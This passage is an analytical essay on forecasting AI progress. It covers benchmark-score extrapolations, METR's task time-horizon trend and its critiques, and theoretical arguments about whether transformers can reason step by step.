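The extrapolation was reasonably accurate about the effect of model size alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves written that large gains would need new algorithms. But the extrapolation greatly overestimated how long models would take to solve the problems, because it assumed a fixed training recipe that researchers could in fact change.

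The 2021 experiments contained signs of what would work. Extra training on mathematics exercises helped a small model about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. Writing out solutions step by step lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that early mistakes were causing errors in later steps. They expected written steps to help once models made fewer of these mistakes. This mechanism-informed forecast was correct, though it had no date.

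### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Forecasts for the board game Go had been wrong in a similar way. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones measures the gap in strength. In 2008 the program MoGo beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone advantage. In 2012 Zen beat another professional, Takemiya Masaki, with four stones, and in 2014 Crazy Stone beat Yoda Norimoto, also with four. A line through the 2008 and 2012 games reaches an even match with a professional in 2015, and one through the 2008 and 2014 games reaches it in 2018.

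Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in a *Wired* article in May 2014 that it would take maybe ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

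Earlier programs chose moves mainly by playing out thousands of semi-random games from each position. AlphaGo kept the search but added neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. In December 2014, Chris Maddison and colleagues had described a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time and, without any search, played about as well as a strong search program. Someone who understood that combining such a network with search should work better than either alone had grounds, fifteen months before the match with Lee, to expect faster progress than extrapolating past results would suggest.

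### How long hard tests last

Both of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, and so did early expectations for FrontierMath. Yang-Hui He, who contributed to its hardest tier, recalls that people thought the test would be safe from AI for years and did not expect scores to pass 5%. The mathematician Terence Tao, commenting on some of the hardest problems before launch, expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years.

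In October 2025, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the FrontierMath problems 32 times to estimate how many were within reach of existing models. He reasoned that if a model can solve a problem occasionally, a later one will probably solve it reliably. By that October, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the share within reach at under 70%. The estimate covered only existing models, and it would have been too low as a forecast for the next generation, since Fable 5 scored 87% the next year.

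Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, against a previous record of 19%. OpenAI had access to 28 of these problems and their solutions, but the model did better on the other 20, solving half of them. On a revised version of the tier, Fable 5 scored 88%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 was therefore close to saturation less than two years after FrontierMath's launch.

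Expectations for Humanity's Last Exam were much more accurate. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The best score at launch, in January 2025, was 8.3%, but they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. The highest score on February 12, 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. With web search and other tools, one model had already passed 50% on the text-only questions in 2025. "Plausible" is too vague to score as a forecast, but the pace they expected was about right.

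Progress on the exam then slowed. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 with tools had the best score in OpenAI's comparison, 65.0%. A log-odds line through the two earlier scores would have given 77%, and a straight line 71%. The table compares the two methods on all three benchmarks, using two early scores for each.

| Benchmark | Scores used | Forecast for | Straight line | Log-odds line | Actual |
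|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021), 50.3% (June 2022) | Late 2024 | Over 100% | 99% | Over 90% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2% (November 2024), 24.8% (September 2025) | July 2026 | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025), 48.4% (February 2026) | September 2026 | 71% | 77% | 65% |

For MATH, both lines reach 90% in the summer of 2023, but OpenAI's o1 passed that mark in late 2024, according to Codesota's *Mathematical Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026). So extrapolating a calendar trend can also overestimate the pace of progress when the line is fitted just after a leap, and using log-odds doesn't prevent this. Faulty questions can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%, which would make a log-odds line overshoot near the top.

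### Testing the method on past data

Individual cases like these are easy to pick after the fact. A backtest is more systematic, since the forecaster fits a method to older models only and checks how well it predicts newer ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) backtested six methods using 38 models and six benchmarks.

Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from either release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either a weighted combination of results on other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers.

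The most accurate method used release date to predict the combined benchmark measure, then used that measure to predict the score, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo in place of the combined measure gave an error of 9.5 points. Predicting the score directly gave an error of 12.5 points from release date and 11.9 from compute. The least accurate method, which predicted Elo from compute and then the score from Elo, had an error of 19.7 points. The two-step methods that start from release date may do better than direct prediction because a general measure is less affected by the peculiarities of a single test. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

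The team then used dates and Elo ratings to forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. They made one forecast for models in a simple set-up and another for models in the best set-up available. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the team's simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% and 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. The lower one was much too low, as the same model scored about 74% in the minimal set-up on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that most of their data predated reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) to write long chains of thought before answering. They expected this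 to make their forecasts too low, and it may well have done so for the minimal set-up.

They were much less certain about RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. Their central estimate for when models would match the expert baseline was around December 2026, but the 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that hardly any outcome could have contradicted the forecast.

### One scale for many benchmarks

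A single benchmark gives a short series, because most models score near zero at first and near the maximum soon after. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. Models that took different tests can be compared as long as enough other models took both.

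The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored 2.65, and extending the trend gives about 4.4 by October 2028. That date hasn't arrived, but a rough early check is possible. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, 0.55 units a year is 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. Extending the trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives 164 to 168 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra led that month with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The pace held, though this isn't a clean test because Epoch AI keeps re-estimating the index as results arrive.

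A forecaster extending the trend a year earlier would have done much worse. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, a gain of 0.17 a year. Extending that pace to August 2025 gives about 2.0, far below GPT-5's 2.65. GPT-4 was unusually strong when it came out, which makes progress through June 2024 look slow, but a more careful analysis also finds a trend break.

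Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. It tested each curve by repeatedly fitting it to the earlier data and checking its predictions over the following six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three measures: the capability index, a combined mathematics score, and the time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time). Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

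The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for it, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The pattern fits the explanation that reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This explanation might help a forecaster judge where the faster trend applies, although the researchers proposed it only after seeing the results.

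### Ranks without distances

A more basic objection is that benchmark scores rank models without measuring how far apart they are in ability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. Similarly, going from 20% to 30% is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%.

The choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to be slowing down, holding steady or speeding up. Suppose successive models score 50%, 73% and 88%. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 23 to 15. In log-odds, the two gains are equal. In odds of a right answer, which go from 1 to 2.7 to 7.3, the gains grow.

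A combined index has the same problem, because the S-shaped formula determines the size of its units. The formula allows some benchmarks to be steeper than others but assumes that all have the same basic shape. If newer tests don't fit that shape, or mostly reward the skills that reasoning models have, the index could bend upward without a matching change in general ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They found, for example, that Claude models did better than the formula implied on SWE-bench Verified but worse on a test involving images.

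The objection is weaker against forecasts of the scores themselves, because a forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified is right or wrong whatever the gap between 80% and 87% represents. But the objection does limit what anyone can conclude from a correct forecast.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested how much the choice of scale matters, using six models that had taken both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit difference between models on MMLU matched a difference on MMLU-Pro of about 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages, and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. Because the log-odds figure was close to 1, MMLU-Pro looked like a harder version of the same test on that scale. Someone joining the two tests into one long trend would get a different slope on each scale.

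Costa also audited the public data behind AI forecasts up to August 2026. Of 62 selected systems, only seven had both a training-compute estimate and a time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. The seven systems are therefore a small, non-random sample for linking compute to that measure of ability.

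The audit also drew 52 of its 71 quantitative results from a single programme run by METR, an organisation that measures time horizons, so any flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52. Costa recommends testing a shared set of models on the old and new versions of a benchmark whenever it changes, rather than abandoning forecasting. Detecting a 10% difference in slope between versions would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, and the comparisons in the audit had six or seven.

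## Extending the length of tasks AI can complete

Test scores stop at 100%, and the units of a combined index depend on its formula. METR, a research non-profit, avoids both problems by measuring how long the tasks an AI model can complete would take a person. This measure has no ceiling, and most people can picture an eight-hour programming job. METR's chart of these time horizons shows what is probably the best-known trend in AI, and several models of when AI will automate research use it as an input.

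### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours.

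METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each model then attempts every task about eight times, with tools for running commands and reading the results, and a computer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

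p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped function from the capability index, so p is 50% when a task is exactly as long as the horizon. The curve is symmetrical in multiples of length. If a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, which are a fifth as long as the horizon, the curve predicts 20% success on five-hour tasks, which are five times as long as the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

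A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. A model with that horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

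The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Extending the line to predict later models' horizons is trend extrapolation.

### What the 2025 trend implied for 2026

In March 2025 METR put the longest horizon at about one hour and the doubling time at about seven months. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The current version of METR's paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

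Twenty months later, in METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The table shows what different assumptions would have implied, starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025.

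| Assumption | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 1 hour |
| All leading models since 2019 | 7 months | 7 hours |
| Models from 2024 only | 4.7 months | 19 hours |
| Faster recent trend | 4 months | 32 hours |
| Reported by METR | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

METR's headline trend was therefore much more accurate than the no-change baseline, but its forecast was almost four times too low. Even the fast end of its 95% interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives only 13 hours. The interval describes uncertainty about the past trend and doesn't allow for a change in that trend.

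Kwa and colleagues had noticed signs of such a change. The horizon for o3 was well above the long-run line, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days (the 4.7 months in the table). Extending the 2024 fit would have given a much closer forecast. But that fit used about a year of data, and to choose it over a six-year trend, a forecaster needed some reason to think the recent models were different, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

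The choice of tasks also mattered. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of around 70 days. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would have grown to more than 400 hours by November 2026. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, might be too low for the easier problems.

METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is imperfect. In early 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the 27-hour figure comes from a further set. Changing the suite can change the score of the same model. METR's earlier figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about three hours.

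This probably doesn't explain the whole miss. If the new tasks had doubled every recent horizon, the comparable figure for November 2026 would be 13.5 hours, still nearly twice what the seven-month trend implied. The average doubling time since March 2025 would then be 5.3 months, instead of the 4.2 months calculated from the raw figures. So growth almost certainly sped up, but it is less clear by how much.

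Progress is also running ahead of METR's longer-range extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, models would reach 167 hours in September 2027 if the latest pace continued. If the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would reach it around the start of June 2028, at the early edge of the projected range.

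### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, published a more cautious extrapolation on January 14, 2026. The leading model was then Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast's median was higher, at 24 hours, because the pace might have increased. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

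This allowed only slightly for faster growth. If task length doubled every four months from five hours at Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, it would reach almost 50 hours by the end of 2026, well above the 80th percentile.

By March 5, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The suite had 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might not be measurable.

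So far the January forecast has done better than the March correction. METR's late-November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median. Another six weeks of growth at the latest pace would bring it to about 35 hours, still below the 80th percentile. The year is not over, METR's figure covers only public models, and the new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length. But for the March guess to be right already, the true figure would have to be almost four times METR's.

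The March correction gave a lot of weight to one noisy measurement. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven if only the private tasks count. Starting from five hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach 6.4 hours after two and a half months, and one that doubles every four months would reach 7.7. The private-task estimate is therefore close to what either trend would predict.

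### Too few long tasks

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and by early 2026 it had few of the latter. None of its roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who recalled the estimate for Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like eight or 20.

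A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, had objected that a developer could raise its model's horizon by doing well on a few of the longest tasks. Most of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks came from a few eight-hour AI research engineering tasks. It succeeded every time on one of them, while Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Still, the example shows that a record can depend on only a few results.

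Because of the curve's shape, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its record improves. In one check, METR's researcher changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit these failures only by making success decline slowly with task length, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

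The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, so the tasks recorded as longest probably include many whose lengths METR overestimated. One researcher estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to tasks of a working year, leaves out all models measured above that limit. This avoids the unreliable measurements but discards the newest evidence about whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Longer tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks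 would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR's main reply is that the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, all capable models get longer horizons and the slope changes little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks nobody had completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

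Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They used models' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people two minutes and tasks that took 30, but it rose steadily with length among shorter and longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that forecasters can't assume the next tenfold increase will take as much improvement as the last one.

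### Tasks that differ from real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace professional workers. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The tasks involve no other people or agents and take place in settings that do not change on their own. Kwa and colleagues had themselves scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work that most of their tasks lacked. In the results Witkin cites, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

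Kwa and colleagues reply that success was rising at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. These results support extending the trend for tasks that a computer can score, but they don't show how long models would take to do a whole job, because even METR's messier tasks were tidier than most office work. METR also found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scores it.

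Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training, and estimates that about a third of the original suite's longer software tasks had public solutions. METR counts 28 of 157 such tasks in the enlarged suite. When it used only private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, with Opus 4.6 the main exception. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the overall trend.

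Witkin's criticism of the human times is harder to dismiss. METR recruited the professionals largely through its employees' contacts and timed about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, which gave people a reason to work slowly, although bonuses for speed partly offset this. The professionals were also new to each task. When METR tried problems from its own codebase, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knew the code 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

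Some readers answered that such errors would inflate all task times by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. Witkin replied that expertise might save proportionally more time on long tasks, which would change the growth rate. Suppose, as an extreme case, that experts would do METR's one-hour tasks five times faster and its 27-hour tasks 18 times faster. The time horizon would then have grown from 12 minutes to 90 minutes since March 2025, doubling about every seven months instead of every four. Nobody has shown that the speedup varies with task length in this way, but METR's data don't rule it out.

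Critics have also begun to compare the trend with companies' records of their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that the tasks models complete in those records are far shorter than the trend implies.

### The curve that was supposed to level off

Growth that looks exponential may turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-shaped curve fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. They used 15 record-setting models, the latest released in November 2025. Their best-fitting curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, so growth in the horizon should already have been slowing.

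They also gave a causal explanation. They suggested that gains from larger models and more data had begun to flatten, but that training models to reason had boosted overall progress again. Those gains would flatten too, ending exponential growth unless developers found something new. A separate forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on the related grounds that reinforcement learning would take up a large share of spending on compute.

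The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the data used to fit it, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favoured the S-shaped curve because it had three adjustable constants instead of two, and because Ge and colleagues had chosen them to minimise this error. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling from two seconds to four the same weight as one from two hours to four, whereas squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were not directly comparable.

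METR objected to S-shaped fits more generally. While growth is still close to exponential, the data contain little information about where it will level off, so small differences in a few points can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Models released since then allow a direct test. An S-shaped curve of this type is steepest at half its maximum. METR's horizons were 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve passing between them would be at about two hours in June, its steepest point, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. But AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the METR paper, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR published that result in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues released their paper and before the suite changed.

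Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its very wide interval was above four hours. By November 2026 the best public model's horizon was nearly seven times the ceiling the curve implied. Errors in the human times can't explain why the curve was so far off, because it was based on the same kind of measurement. The exponential forecast was also too low, but by a much smaller factor.

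Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplied one S-shaped curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. In this model, progress in reasoning was fastest in June 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown, but five months of later data are too few to reject the model. The broader claim, that growth will stop without new breakthroughs, is even harder to score because Ge and colleagues did not define a breakthrough. They presented their work as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, and accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible.

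### Work that needs judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that have no automatic test. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

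This is roughly what we would expect if the explanation based on reinforcement learning is right, since no computer can quickly check whether a research question was worth asking. Epoch AI had warned that the acceleration it measured might not extend to tasks that are hard to check. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. Those results are a reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to all research, but they don't show that judgment has stopped improving.

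Cotra raises a different doubt about extending the trend to months or years. METR counts something as a long task only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a software project that would take one person six months usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can share.

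If most large projects split up in this way, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. A forecaster who expected AI to complete year-long projects only when the trend line reached 2,000 hours would then be much too late. Cotra doubts that the division would work completely, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding that written instructions don't fully capture. Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

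## Arguments that neural networks could not learn to reason

Critics of neural networks have often argued from a network's design that there are things it could never do. Unlike the forecasts discussed so far, these architectural arguments depend on claims about what happens inside a network. They are the purest form of mechanism-informed judgment, and some rest on mathematical proofs.

Most of these arguments concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer reads all the tokens of its input at once and passes them through a fixed number of layers to produce one new token. To write a longer text, the model adds that token to its input and runs again, a procedure called autoregressive generation. A limit on what the model can compute in one pass may therefore not apply when it makes thousands of passes.

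### What one pass can compute

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, then asks where each cup ended up. A person following the swaps one by one would take twice as long for twice as many swaps. A team could go faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is.

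Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this limit. They showed that a circuit of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. If TC⁰ is as limited as most complexity theorists believe, a transformer can't reliably solve large systems of linear equations in one pass, decide whether a long logical formula can be true, or solve planning problems in general.

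The theorem supports the prediction that making the model larger will not remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They saw this as a potential weakness in scaling itself, because developers need that parallelism to train very large models.

The theorem still stands, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still treat circuits as the best measure of what transformers can compute. But the theorem doesn't give an input length at which a real model must fail. With the pairing method, about 20 layers could in principle track a million swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal also said that their proof did not cover models that read their own earlier output, as language models do when they write.

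Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) addressed that case in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A model tracking the cups can write down their order after every swap, so it has to apply only one swap in each pass. The written tokens serve as memory, so the model can carry out more sequential steps by writing more tokens.

How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can track the cups and carry out any other procedure that reads its input once using a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. Deciding whether a long formula can be true probably remains out of reach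 in general, as it does for ordinary programs.

These results show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but not that training will find those weights, and the proofs assume a slightly idealised transformer. Still, they remove the main reason for thinking that the design rules out long step-by-step reasoning. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It also notes that telling a model to think step by step helps even without examples, and that showing it examples whose steps are wrong helps too. Part of the benefit probably comes from the extra computation, whatever the steps contain.

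The 2022 theorem was correct, but it did not follow that language models cannot reason. In 2021 and early 2022, before the theorem appeared, researchers had published ways to make models write out intermediate steps.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a less formal version of the argument in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He pointed out that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whereas people think longer about harder questions. He expected many systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models.

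Six months later OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. It spends more computation on harder questions by writing a longer chain of thought, one token at a time. LeCun had noted in the interview that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, which implies that a model can use more computation by writing a longer answer. He was right that something was missing and that developers would soon supply it, but wrong about what kind of system would do so.

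### When small errors multiply

Longer chains of thought also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Over 1,000 steps, these chances fall to 0.004% and 37%.

LeCun applied this calculation to the tokens of an answer and concluded that autoregressive models drift exponentially away from correct answers. On this view, training could make the errors rarer, but only a different kind of model could remove the problem. He called independence "a very strong assumption" in the 2024 interview. PPC Land reported that he was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025.

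*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provided experimental support for this view. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on longer ones. To test whether training on the task would help, the team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on solutions with every step written out, and when they continued training far beyond the point where scores had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 for one run.

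The mistakes suggested that the models were matching patterns. The models tended to learn the first and last digits of the product, which depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers. When a model gave the right answer to a four-digit by two-digit multiplication problem, its working contained at least one error 82% of the time.

Dziri and colleagues blamed these failures on accumulating errors, and wrote that telling a model to produce a step-by-step solution could not resolve the problem. The failures are not examples of the one-pass limit, since they note that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they used.

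Their proof shows what that conclusion depends on. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and c an upper limit on the chance that a wrong one comes right again. If s(n) is the chance that the calculation is correct after n steps, then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s(n − 1) + c

In the long run, accuracy can't stay above c / (c + ε), where ε is the chance that a step introduces an error and c is the chance that a step corrects one. Dziri and colleagues assumed c was tiny, reasoning that a model working from a wrong intermediate result would reach the right one only by luck. If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, long-run accuracy is at most about 9%. But if the model could correct 9% of its wrong results at each step, the ceiling would be 90%, however long the task.

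The forecast therefore depended on whether models could learn to notice and correct their mistakes, which multiplying probabilities cannot determine. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) makes the same point about LeCun's version of the argument. The algebra is right, but a model that uses a program to check its steps can go back and try again.

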